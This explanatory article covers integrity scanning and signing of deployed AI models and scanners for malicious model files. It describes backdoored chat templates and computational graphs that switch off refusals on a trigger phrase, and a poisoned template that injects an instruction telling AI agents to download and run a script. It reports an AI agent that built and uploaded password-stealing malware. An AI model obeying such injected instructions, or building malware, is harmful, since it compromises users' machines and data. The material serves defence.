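# Continuous scanning of AI models and their hosting environments for tampering, and automated security response with human oversight

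## What counts as tampering with an AI model, and what are operators asked to do about it?

In continuous scanning for tampering, an organisation that runs an AI model repeatedly checks, while the model is in service, that nobody has altered it without permission. The checks also cover the hosting environment, meaning the storage, servers, containers (sealed packages in which software runs), accounts and networks used to keep the model and serve it to users. In automated response, software takes some defensive steps by itself when a check fails, such as cutting off an account or restoring an earlier copy of the model, and people supervise or approve the rest. Both practices appear in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guide by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

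Tampering means any unauthorised change to a model, to the files that control how it runs, or to the systems that serve it. The definition has to be this broad because a deployed model consists of many files. The weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, take up nearly all the space. The other files include configuration files, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), a chat template, the code that loads everything, and sometimes a computational graph that fixes the order of the calculations. Each of these files is a model artifact, and changing a few lines in a small one can alter what users receive as much as replacing the weights would.

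### From the developer's release to a user's answer

A bank that runs a published language model on its own servers may never use the developer's original files. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically publish weights at full numerical precision, and volunteers then produce the compressed ("quantized") versions that people deploy. If the bank downloads one of these versions, a stranger has already had the chance to edit the model. About nine in ten of the quantized models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models, use a format called GGUF, which packs the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template into a single file.

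Fogel and colleagues tested an attack that changes a model's chat template but not its weights. The template is a small program that runs on every request and turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The researchers altered it to insert hidden instructions whenever a user's message contained a chosen phrase. Across eighteen models, the phrase cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and without the phrase they measured no loss. Behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears is called a backdoor. The altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face.

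The bank downloads its copy from a registry, a store that supplies models to other machines. The registry may be a public hub, a private store inside the bank, or one feeding the other. Someone who breaks into the registry or steals a publisher's password can replace a file for everyone downstream. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, add that an attacker could swap the file in transit to or from a hub. The risk continues after the first download. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) treats updates as a separate stage because they often spread automatically, without manual review, through a channel the operator already trusts. Attackers can also claim the name of a model its owner has retired. A bank that examined the original carefully could therefore receive an altered version months later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications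 Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, group attacks on the registry, the update system and the running environment as "live model poisoning", and argue that operators should expect such security threats when running these systems.

Inside the bank, the model is kept in central storage and on the disk of each server that runs it. The people best placed to alter it there are the bank's own administrators and engineers, and anyone who has taken over their accounts. Gan and Ghodsi cite an insider case at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, where an intern sabotaged internal models. The disk also holds the libraries and drivers the model depends on. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn that an attacker who compromises one of these can affect the model, while most verification covers only the model artifact.

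To start the model, the server reads the file from disk into main memory and copies the weights to the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do the calculating. If the bank verified the file beforehand, an intruder could change the model between verification and use. This interval, the check-use gap, is longer for big models. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs say that verifying a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. To exploit the gap in memory, an attacker would need considerable power over the machine, such as control of the operating system or of the hypervisor, the software that lets several virtual machines share one computer.

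A server answers requests using the copy of the weights loaded into GPU memory, which may stay there for as long as the server runs. Rechecking the file on disk can't detect changes to that copy. Some servers also load weights directly from storage to the GPU for speed, which bypasses the main processor and any verification that happens there.

The last place where tampering can occur is the serving configuration, the settings that the server applies around each request. These include the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation), adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model), filters on the output, and the rules that decide which copy of the model answers. An application engineer may be allowed to edit these settings without having access to the weights. An attacker who obtains the same permission needs no other access to tamper with the model.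 Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker gained lasting influence over a model's behaviour by changing only the system prompt.

### Three questions that need separate answers

When a supplier or scanner labels a model "clean", this may mean that the model has not changed since the operator approved it, that it contained no malicious code on arrival, or that it has no hidden unwanted behaviour.

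An operator can check whether a model has changed by recording its hash at approval and comparing it with one computed later. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity vouched for a given hash. Model signing has its own tools and standards, but they all protect only the files somebody chose to include. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), deployments commonly sign the weights or the container but leave out templates and metadata, since developers regard those as interface code that they will want to edit. Signing the whole bundle, and verifying it when the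 model runs, would have defeated the attack described in that paper.

A model can be unchanged since its approval and still be compromised. If the bank had approved one of the files with a backdoored template, the hash would have matched every day afterwards, because the backdoor was already in the file. Hashes and signatures show that a file matches what its source published, but they miss anything that happened to it before then, according to guidance from agencies in eight countries, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published on 6 March 2026.

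Malicious code is a separate concern, because it harms the operator's computer, for example by stealing passwords when someone loads the file. If a scanner finds none, the bank still knows little about how the model behaves. Gan and Ghodsi describe research on neural networks that misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and that an attacker could quietly substitute for good ones. The backdoor in such a network can be entirely in the weights, which are numbers, so there is no code to find. Scanning the file for malicious code on arrival also doesn't stop an insider from editing the weights later.

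Finally, a model file can be dangerous even if the bank has tested the model at length and found no hidden unwanted behaviour. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. Two came from an account called Mir2k. Each contained a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control a Windows computer, stored after the end of the model data, where the loading software never reads. The weights worked, and the models answered normally until 26 November, when whoever ran the account rewrote the chat templates so that the models asked users to run a command that would unpack the trojan.

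An operator who downloaded a Mir2k model early and left it alone would have had malicious code, but no change since approval and no odd behaviour to notice. An operator who accepted the new template would have had all three problems: malicious code, a change since approval and odd behaviour. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, reported for the Hong Kong news site HK01 that Hugging Face had removed the models by 29 November, when downloads stood at 2,807. Download figures do not count individual people, and the count of five models is a minimum because it includes only those that one researcher's scan could recognise.

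The March 2026 guidance separates the dangers in a similar way, with separate headings for malicious code in a model package, poisoned models, and malware hidden in weights or metadata. But it counts a backdoor as a malicious modification of the model, which blurs the distinction between whether a model has changed and how it behaves. If the original developer trained in the backdoor, it was already in the model the bank approved. Read strictly, scanning for tampering shows only whether something has changed, so an operator needs other tools to answer the other two questions.

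### What the April 2024 guidance asks for

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is meant for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed, on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially in high-threat, high-value environments. It does not cover organisations that only use a model another company hosts. In its press release, NSA (2024) named owners of national security systems and defence contractors as the intended readers, but said the advice was also relevant to anyone who brings AI into a managed environment. In *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) encourages organisations to apply the advice where it fits. These are recommendations, and the issuing agencies expect readers to adapt them to their own threats.

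Much of the advice concerns preparation. The agencies tell operators to inspect a new model in a secure development zone, with AI-specific scanners "if and when available", before running it in the working environment. Operators should then make hashes and encrypted copies of each release and archive them in a tamper-proof location. The hash values, the encryption keys or both go into a secure vault or a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys. Storing the hash separately from the model matters because an intruder who could rewrite both could make them match, and a comparison would then miss the change. The archived release serves as the known-good copy, an approved version kept where an intruder on the serving system cannot alter it.

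The agencies recommend that only a small set of privileged users have access to the weights, under two-person control so that nobody can act on them alone. This is the document's most relevant measure for a case like ByteDance's, because a single insider with valid credentials does little that intrusion detection would flag.

While the model is in service, operators should perform "continuous scans" of models and their hosting environments for tampering. They should also monitor the model's architecture and configuration settings for unauthorised changes, log its inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and automate the alerts. They need a way to block suspected users immediately or, in a major incident, to cut all inbound connections to the model. They should also prepare for automated rollback, which replaces a running model or system with its last known-good copy.

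In a large organisation the alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches them and responds to incidents. Suppose the bank's SOC receives an alert that the hash of a chat template on one server no longer matches the record. The analyst on duty begins with triage, deciding whether to close the alert, investigate it or act on it. If an engineer installed an approved update and forgot to record the new hash, the alert is a false positive, an alert about something harmless. A team that sees many of these has less time for the real ones. If nobody can account for the change, the analyst turns to a playbook, a written or coded sequence of response steps for that type of incident. The early steps are usually for containment, which means stopping the intrusion from spreading, for instance by isolating the server or revoking a credential. Rollback comes afterwards, once there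 is reason to think that the intruder can't repeat the change.

Software could do nearly all of this without the analyst. In two places, the guidance recommends a human-in-the-loop, which ordinarily means that a person must approve an action before it happens. For rollback, a person serves as a "failsafe" for advanced deployments. Operators who consider using further AI to make their automation more efficient should weigh the risks and benefits and keep a human in the loop "where needed". The agencies do not list the actions that need one. For example, disconnecting every inbound connection would stop an attack but also shut out every customer, and the guidance does not specify whether software may do it without a person's approval. Later standards and laws address human approval.

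The document also doesn't specify how often to scan. "Continuous" could mean every time a server loads the model, every hour or every night. Gan and Ghodsi favour regular checks, ideally one before every use, but each scan of a large model takes processor time. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that verifying dozens of model variants daily could take an operator hours of computation. With hourly scans, an intruder's change can stay in place for up to an hour before a scan could detect it, compared with up to a day for nightly scans, which use about one twenty-fourth of the computation.

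## How can an operator tell that a model file has changed?

Comparing two hashes is easy, but it is harder to build a record that an intruder cannot rewrite and to make the comparison early enough for the result to be useful.

### The signed manifest

On the day the bank approves a model, a program hashes every model artifact and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. The remaining steps come from *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, NVIDIA and IBM. The program puts the manifest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, so that any machine listing the same files produces the same bytes. It can also hash the manifest to get one root hash for the whole model. Then it signs the manifest, and the bank stores the signed manifest apart from the model.

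To check the model later, a verifying program confirms the signature, reads the expected hashes from the manifest, and compares them with newly computed hashes of the files on disk. If any hash differs, the whole model fails. It should also fail if there is a file the manifest doesn't list, because loading software may read that file even though every listed hash still matches. Exceptions to the check can also hide changes. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models set the checking tool to skip two paths that belong to Git, the version-control system. That is reasonable for files the model never uses, but the check won't detect changes in the skipped paths.

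An unsigned manifest reveals a changed model only if the intruder does not update the manifest to match. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a small Python library that checks a model before loading it, and reports tests of the library against eight kinds of substitution. The check passed when Dhekne replaced both a model and its unsigned manifest. When the library was set to require authentication, it rejected an unsigned model and manifest that had replaced signed ones.

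Modelstamp authenticates manifests with a shared secret, so any machine that can verify a manifest can also forge one. Dhekne's tests confirmed that a manifest forged with the secret passes verification. Public-key signatures avoid this by using a private key to sign and a public key that can only verify. The bank can therefore put the public key on hundreds of servers without letting any of them approve a model.

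The verifier also has to know whose signature to expect. An attacker can sign an altered model with their own valid key, so CoSAI tells operators to check the signer's identity against the operator's policy before checking any hashes. Getting the right keys and identities to users is an old problem. Josefsson (2026) complained on the oss-security mailing list that the newer signing tools don't address it, whereas the much older PGP system is at least an attempt to. The bank's remedy is a written rule naming which identity may sign which model.

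### Finding where the change is

An ordinary hash of a 140 GB file can show that the file has changed, but a Merkle tree can also show where. To build the tree, a program cuts the file into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the last step until one root hash remains. If the operator has kept the intermediate hashes, they can find an altered block by starting at the root and following the branch that no longer matches. With 1 MB blocks, the file has 140,000 blocks and the search takes about 18 steps. The block hashes take up about 4.5 MB.

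The tree makes a changed block faster to find, but the verifier still has to read every block to know that none has changed. The tree also lets several processors hash different blocks at once. An ordinary SHA-256 calculation has to go through the file in order, and Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with only 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a main processor.

Blocks can also follow the structure of the model. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one hash per layer, so that a mismatch identifies the layer. The document is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. Knowing the layer helps with triage. If an engineer has permission to retrain the last four layers and the mismatch is in the model's second layer, the analyst knows that the approved work does not account for it.

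### What a public log adds

Anyone who copies a long-lived signing key can sign in the owner's name, perhaps for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the key with a certificate that expires almost at once. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training system proves its identity to a certificate authority, receives a certificate that lasts long enough to sign one model, and signs the model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a public record of signing events. Users can verify the model long after the certificate has expired, because they also receive proof that the log contains the entry.

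The log lets a company detect misuse of its signing identity. If a rogue employee signs an altered model as the company, the log records the signature, and the company can find it by comparing the log with its own list of releases. But the log doesn't prevent the signing, and it helps only if someone checks it. Google (2025), announcing version 1.0 of an open-source model-signing library, claimed that the log also rules out "split-view" attacks, in which one victim receives a different model from everyone else. That claim is too strong if it refers to the log alone. Josefsson points out that the design relies on monitors and witnesses, other parties who watch the log. Without them, the log's operator could in principle show different records to different people.

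### The OpenSSF specification and who uses it

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) turned these ideas into a common format in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single small signature file that sits beside the model and covers its weights, configuration and tokenizer, and optionally its datasets. Because the signature is detached, it works with any model format and leaves the model unchanged. Publishers may sign with a company's own certificates, a bare key, or Sigstore. A bank that doesn't want to reveal its internal models in a public log can run a private Sigstore instance, but its own staff must then monitor the log.

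NVIDIA was the first large adopter of model signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, including a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1. Adoption is more limited elsewhere. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google's model hub Kaggle has "integrated" signing, but also describes the work as a prototype and an experiment, in which the hub automatically signed models on upload. IBM signs its Granite models and calls the feature experimental. As of October 2026, Hugging Face does not appear to have introduced signing across its hub, although any publisher there can place a signature file next to the weights.

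So an operator who downloads a model from Hugging Face will usually have to make the first manifest itself. Without a publisher's signature, that manifest won't reveal changes made before the download.

### Files beyond the weights

An operator who hashes only the weights misses changes to the computational graph as well as to chat templates. Formats such as ONNX store this graph in the model file. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a few calculations to the graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, without changing the trained weights. The additions suppressed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but only when a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message. On a standard set of such requests, the share that succeeded rose from zero to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Responses took 1.2% longer, about five milliseconds, which few operators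 would notice.

This attack changes a hash of the complete graph but not a checksum of the weights alone. Schulz and colleagues call traditional model checksums ineffective against it, which is true of checksums computed over the weights. Their first recommendation is to hash or sign the full graph. They also recommend comparing deployed graphs with stored baselines and passing any difference to a person. A public registry of approved graph hashes, which they propose, would help operators who have no trustworthy baseline of their own.

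The software around the model can also change while the model files stay the same. The Modelstamp library records the versions of Python and selected libraries when someone saves a model, then compares them with the current versions before loading it. Dhekne tested Modelstamp in 14 controlled comparisons. It reported a minor update to scikit-learn, which the saved model depended on, and ignored simultaneous updates to six packages the model didn't use. This matters because a server's software changes often, and a check that reported every change would overwhelm the SOC with false positives.

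Modelstamp has large gaps as a defence for a language-model server. It tracks nine packages, all from conventional machine learning, and does not record GPU drivers or NVIDIA's CUDA software. A hash mismatch stops loading, but by default a version mismatch only produces a warning. Modelstamp also checks libraries by version number, so it would miss an intruder's edits to a library that leave the number unchanged. The bank would do better to hash the whole container image and list that hash in the manifest.

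System prompts, adapters and routing rules also belong in a manifest. Application engineers may edit them every week, so the bank could keep them in a second manifest with its own approvers. A routine prompt change then wouldn't require anyone to re-sign 140 GB of weights.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose the bank runs a 140 GB model (roughly 70 billion parameters at two bytes each) on 200 servers, each with a copy on its own disk. Dhekne measured verification at about 307 MiB (322 MB) per second on files of up to 1 GiB. If that speed holds for larger files and the disk can keep up, scanning one copy takes a little over seven minutes.

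Suppose a scan starts every hour and an intruder replaces the file at a random moment. A scan already under way may have passed the altered part, so the safe assumption is that only a later scan will detect the change. The wait for the next scan is between zero and 60 minutes, and averages 30. That scan takes seven minutes to produce the hash. The average delay is half the interval plus the scan time, or 37 minutes, and the longest is the full interval plus the scan time, or 67 minutes.

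| A scan starts every | Average delay | Longest delay | Share of one processor core, per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 h 7 min | 24 h 7 min | 0.5% |
| 1 hour | 37 min | 67 min | 12% |
| 15 minutes | 15 min | 22 min | 48% |
| 7¼ minutes (back to back) | 11 min | 14½ min | 100% |

Scanning hourly instead of nightly cuts the average detection delay by more than eleven hours. Scanning continuously instead of hourly cuts it by another 26 minutes but uses eight times as much processor time. Across the 200 servers, hourly scanning keeps the equivalent of 24 processor cores permanently busy and reads 672 terabytes a day from disk.

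Other ways to detect changes sooner require less computing. Dhekne's library verified a 10 MiB file in 0.03 seconds, so the bank could check its templates, tokenizer and configuration every minute and leave the weights to the hourly scan. If a GGUF file contains all of these, the operator can hash the front of the file separately. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, needed only the first 8 to 16 MB of each such file to read its metadata. Staggering the scans helps against an intruder who alters every server at once. With 200 hourly scans spread evenly, a new scan begins every 18 seconds, and the first alarm comes about seven and a half minutes after the change. A change on a single server still takes 37 minutes on average to detect.

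Periodic scans can miss brief changes. If an altered file is on the disk for ten minutes, an hourly scan has about a one-in-six chance of running in that time. A server that starts up during those ten minutes keeps the altered model in memory long after the original file is restored.

Checking the file each time it loads deals with that case, because the server won't start if the hashes don't match. This adds seven minutes to start-up, which matters most when the bank is adding servers to handle a rush of customers. A server that runs for two months without restarting also goes unchecked for that time. A check at deployment takes even less work, since it happens once per release. It catches a file that someone swapped in the registry or in transit, but it can't detect later changes.

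Checks triggered by a write detect changes fastest. The operating system can notify a monitoring program as soon as anything modifies a model file. Approved model files should rarely change in place, so the notification alone justifies an alert, before any hashing begins. But an intruder who controls the operating system can suppress the notification, and a server may receive none when another machine writes to shared storage. The bank can combine the methods by alerting on writes, verifying files at deployment and before every load, and scanning hourly or nightly for changes the other checks missed. If it can run only one check, the one before loading is the best choice, because it is the only one that stops an altered file from reaching customers.

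### Closing the check-use gap

Even a check before loading leaves a check-use gap if the server reads the file once to verify it and again to use it. For the first bytes of the bank's 140 GB model, the gap is at least seven minutes. CoSAI recommends verifying the model just before it goes from disk to memory, which shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

A model repository can change between the moment a library checks it and the moment the library downloads the rest of its files. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), from the security company Zafran, describes such a flaw in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image, video and audio models. Some model repositories include their own code, which diffusers is supposed to refuse to run unless the user has set an option named trust_remote_code. The library checked the configuration it fetched in one request, then downloaded everything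 else in a second. Each request took the newest version at that moment, so if the repository changed in between, the library could run code it had never checked. The window lasted about 0.3 seconds and existed only the first time a user downloaded the model. Any one download was unlikely to coincide with a change, but Zaban and Shani judged that an attacker controlling a popular repository could exploit some downloads.

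They trace all the flaws they describe to a check-use problem, but only CVE-2026-45804, in diffusers, depended on timing. In another, the checking code and the loading code used different rules to recognise custom code. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, records three more variants in which the check sat inside the download function, so anything that bypassed the download also bypassed the check. The flaws that didn't depend on timing received higher severity scores, 8.8 out of 10 against 7.5, and speeding up the second request would not have fixed them. Hugging Face instead moved the check to the point where the library loads the code, in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026.

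Operators can apply the same principle to weights. The bank can copy the model into a folder that only the verifying program can write to, then check it and load it from there. Alternatively, the loader can hash each piece of data as it passes into memory and refuse to serve the model if the final result is wrong. The file is then read only once, so an attacker can't change it between the check and the load. Gan and Ghodsi's system takes this approach on the GPU. For downloads, Zaban and Shani advise pinning a revision, which means requesting one exact version of a repository instead of the newest. They also found a related flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. It could fetch newer code than the user had approved and run it after printing a warning, which gives little protection if nobody reads the log.

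### Approving a model that was meant to change

Fine-tuning and quantisation are legitimate changes to the weights, but they change every hash of the weights, so the old manifest can't be used to verify the new model. The bank needs a procedure for replacing it. If engineers can simply re-hash whatever is on the server, an intruder with an engineer's account can alter the weights and record the new hashes as approved.

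In a sound procedure, the fine-tuning job checks the original model against its manifest before running, then hashes its output immediately, before anyone can touch the files. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. The new manifest records the parent model's hash, so the bank can trace the model back to the release it first approved. Someone other than the engineer who ran the job then tests the result and signs. If some layers were supposed to stay frozen, Gan and Ghodsi's per-layer hashes let the approver confirm that they haven't changed. If the job produced an adapter, approval is simpler because the original weights keep their old hash and only the small new file needs one.

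Tests matter here because converting a model can go wrong even without tampering. Schulz and colleagues cite an evaluation of the ONNX format's own optimiser on more than 500 models, in which nearly 30% of the image and other classification networks changed in accuracy.

If a model has been quantised, the operator also needs to know whether the compressed file came from the weights that the developer signed. If a volunteer made the file, the volunteer's signature proves only who made it. An outsider could check the file's origin by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, much as the Debian project can rebuild over 96% of its software packages to identical bytes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found none that recorded enough information for this check. Two honest conversions of the same model can also produce different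 files, because the conversion involves choosing a scale for each small group of weights, and tiny rounding differences between computers can change that choice.

Exact reproduction is more feasible than the result of zero out of 198 suggests. For four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out the two missing details, which were a compiler setting that affects rounding and the precision used for each part of the model. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary x86 processors and five of eight on ARM processors. One compiler setting made the output identical on every platform they tried, with almost no loss of quality.

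The bank can quantise the signed original itself, on two separate machines with identical settings, and approve the result only if the hashes match. A match establishes that nobody tampered with the conversion, but if the original weights were malicious, the converted ones will be too. This method is simpler than Sharif's proposal, which sets error limits for each layer and suggests rejecting converted files that exceed them. Liu and Tsai's tests give a good reason not to rely on such limits. Random alterations to as many as 0.2% of the weights could hide within normal rounding differences, and a small edit aimed at particular weights escaped their statistical test altogether.

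Replacing a manifest doesn't invalidate the old model's signature. In Dhekne's tests, an older signed pair passed verification when it replaced the current one. An intruder could use this to bring back a version with a known weakness. The bank therefore needs a separate protected record of which version each server should be running, and a rollback has to update that record. The bank can't revoke every old signature instead, because rollback depends on restoring an earlier version.

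### A stolen key or a dishonest verifier

The checks described so far assume that the signing key is safe and that the verifying program reports what it finds. An intruder who steals the key can sign altered models, which will then pass verification. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack to illustrate the danger of attackers signing malicious files. In a scheme with several levels of keys, the damage depends on which key is stolen. Sharif notes that whoever obtains the root key can forge the whole chain of records, from training data to the model's answers, and proposes keeping that key in a hardware security module and requiring several people to be present when it is used.

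A hardware module stops an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the machine connected to it may still be able to request signatures. Similarly, Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave no lasting key to steal, but someone who takes over the account or build system that Sigstore recognises can obtain a new certificate and sign as the company. The log will contain that signature, but the company may notice it only if it reads the entries for its own name.

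A compromised verifier is worse, since it can report a match without reading the file. Dhekne states that Modelstamp cannot protect against this, or against an attacker who controls the operating system or the Python interpreter. The bank can make this attack harder by running the verifier under a different administrator's control, sending results to a separate machine, and treating a missing report as an alert. It can also occasionally plant a harmless altered file to confirm that the alarm still works. None of this helps if the server's operating system gives the verifier the original bytes and gives the model loader different ones. To detect that, the bank needs evidence from outside the operating system, such as hardware attestation or a disk scan run from another machine.

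## How do scanners find malicious code in a model file, and how often do they miss it?

The bank needs to check a downloaded model's files for code that would attack its servers before it records their first hashes, because later hash checks won't reveal code that was already there. A static scanner looks for such code by reading the files without loading them. A dynamic scanner loads the model on an isolated machine and records what happens.

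### Why loading a model can run a program

A trained model is a set of objects in a computer's memory. Python's standard tool for saving these objects to a file and rebuilding them later is called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and one of these instructions can tell Python to call a named function. Software normally uses this instruction to construct the model's layers, but an attacker can use it to name a function that runs commands on the computer. Python may call that function while loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

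Many types of file can contain pickle data. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) explains that PyTorch puts a pickle inside a ZIP archive, and that scikit-learn models use either pickle or the related joblib format. Some NumPy files also contain pickles.

Weight-only formats such as Safetensors and GGUF have no instruction for calling a function. The file gives the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of numbers), and the loader copies the numbers into memory. A bug in the loader could still let a malformed file do harm. TensorFlow's SavedModel format is riskier because it stores a computational graph, and some of the operations allowed in a graph can read files or open network connections. Ali and Case cite earlier work in which researchers used these legitimate operations to leak files and gain control of a command line.

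Düzgün explains that the Safetensors loader rejects a file unless its declared tensors fill it exactly, whereas GGUF loaders read the parts listed in the header and ignore the rest, including anything after the weights. The Mir2k trojan was in the ignored part.

Chat templates are dangerous in either format, since a Safetensors model has the same kind of template in a separate file. Loaders written in C++, such as llama.cpp, run the template in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, but a template can do harm just by adding text to the conversation. Düzgün's scan also found three models from an account called timdedid that contained no trojan. When a user's message included a trigger phrase, their templates inserted a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid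 a RAT* (2026) gives the phrase as "What is", which almost any user might type.

Many repositories also include ordinary Python code. A configuration file can name Python files that define the model, and Hugging Face's transformers library will run them if the user has set trust_remote_code. The diffusers flaws allowed repositories to bypass this option. The security company JFrog found such an attack on 24 November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent had built and uploaded a fake Llama model whose configuration pointed to code for stealing passwords and keys. The agent then tested the model on its own machine, and the code sent the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face.

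The fake Llama model also carried the malicious code in two pickle files, which recent versions of PyTorch do not run by default. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, only code and configuration. It gave a scanner that looks for dangerous pickles nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

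In May 2026 an attacker put malicious code in a companion script that users had to run themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for removing personal information from text. The repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script, loader.py, that fetched password-stealing software for Windows. It reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine reported that HiddenLayer called the figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", so the number of victims is unknown.

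The script got its instructions from a public text-sharing site. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attackers could therefore switch to different malware without editing the repository. Such a switch would not have changed any hash in the bank's manifest. A scanner could flag a script that downloads and runs something, but it could not determine from the repository alone what the script would download later.

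Datasets can also contain code. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a dataset's loading script and a template in its configuration, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). A bank that scans only the files containing weights would miss all these cases.

### Denylists, allowlists and sandboxes

Most static scanners use a denylist, a list of functions that a model should have no reason to call. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, reads the instructions in a pickle file and flags any that name a listed function. ModelScan does the same for a wider range of formats. Their typical error is to miss a dangerous function that isn't on the list. Python and its machine-learning packages contain many functions that can run a command indirectly, and researchers at the security company Checkmarx found several that PickleScan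 didn't list. ReversingLabs, another security company, concluded that such lists can't keep up as attackers change their methods.

A longer denylist doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same function can be harmless in one model and malicious in another. Ali and Case found that ModelScan falsely flagged 16 of 252 harmless files because its denylist includes getattr, a common Python function that looks up part of an object. PickleScan flagged the same 16 files.

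A denylist also fails if the scanner can't read the file. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models that ReversingLabs discovered, both containing deliberately broken pickles. PickleScan reported an error when it reached the break but did not flag the dangerous function before it, which Python would already have run. The models had apparently been on the hub for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved PickleScan's handling of broken files. The bank can guard against similar gaps by treating any scanner error as a failed scan.

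An allowlist blocks every function not known to be necessary. PickleBall, a research system, analyses the source code of a machine-learning library to work out which functions are needed to load a particular type of model, then blocks all others at load time. This also blocks newly discovered attack functions, because they were never on the list. Ali and Case report that PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in its own test set, but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones (20%). Some of the harmless models it blocked used older function names, and others loaded a second pickle later.

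MalHug, another static system, checks more than function names. It extracts suspicious code from models and dataset loading scripts, traces how data moves through the code, and compares the result with known malicious patterns. Ali and Case report that it identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face. That count alone doesn't show how many MalHug missed.

Running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, makes the attacker's choice of function less important. Whichever function the attacker uses to steal a file, the program must ask the operating system to open it, and the sandbox can record that request, known as a system call. The typical error with this method is missing malicious code that does nothing during the test, perhaps because it is waiting for a particular date or input.

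Sandboxes can also raise false alarms, because loading an ordinary PyTorch model may produce thousands of system calls from PyTorch itself, GPU software and other libraries. Ali and Case describe an earlier system in which 84% of the flagged models were false positives. DynaHug, a more recent system, learns the usual system calls of harmless models and flags any model that departs from them. When Ali and Case tried it on PickleBall's test set, it flagged all 336 files, harmless and malicious alike. The test was hard for DynaHug because it needs a separate classifier for each type of task. The classifier they used was trained only on text-generation models, while the test set contained many other types.

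### How ModelShield connects an action to the model

Ali and Case built ModelShield to separate the model's own actions from background activity. It identifies the file format and creates a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model, so that it can run the model as well as load it. Running the model is necessary because some malicious code starts only when the model produces an answer.

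ModelShield then replaces the framework's loading and answering functions with wrapped versions. When a wrapped function starts, it records whether the model is loading or running. It also stores an identifier with the current thread's number in a table in the kernel, the core of the operating system. (A thread is one sequence of instructions that a program is carrying out.) At each system call, small monitoring programs in the kernel look up the thread number and attach the identifier to their record of the call.

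Malicious code often starts other programs to do its work. ModelShield copies the identifier each time a thread starts another thread or program, so it can trace a network connection back to the model even if three other programs ran in between.

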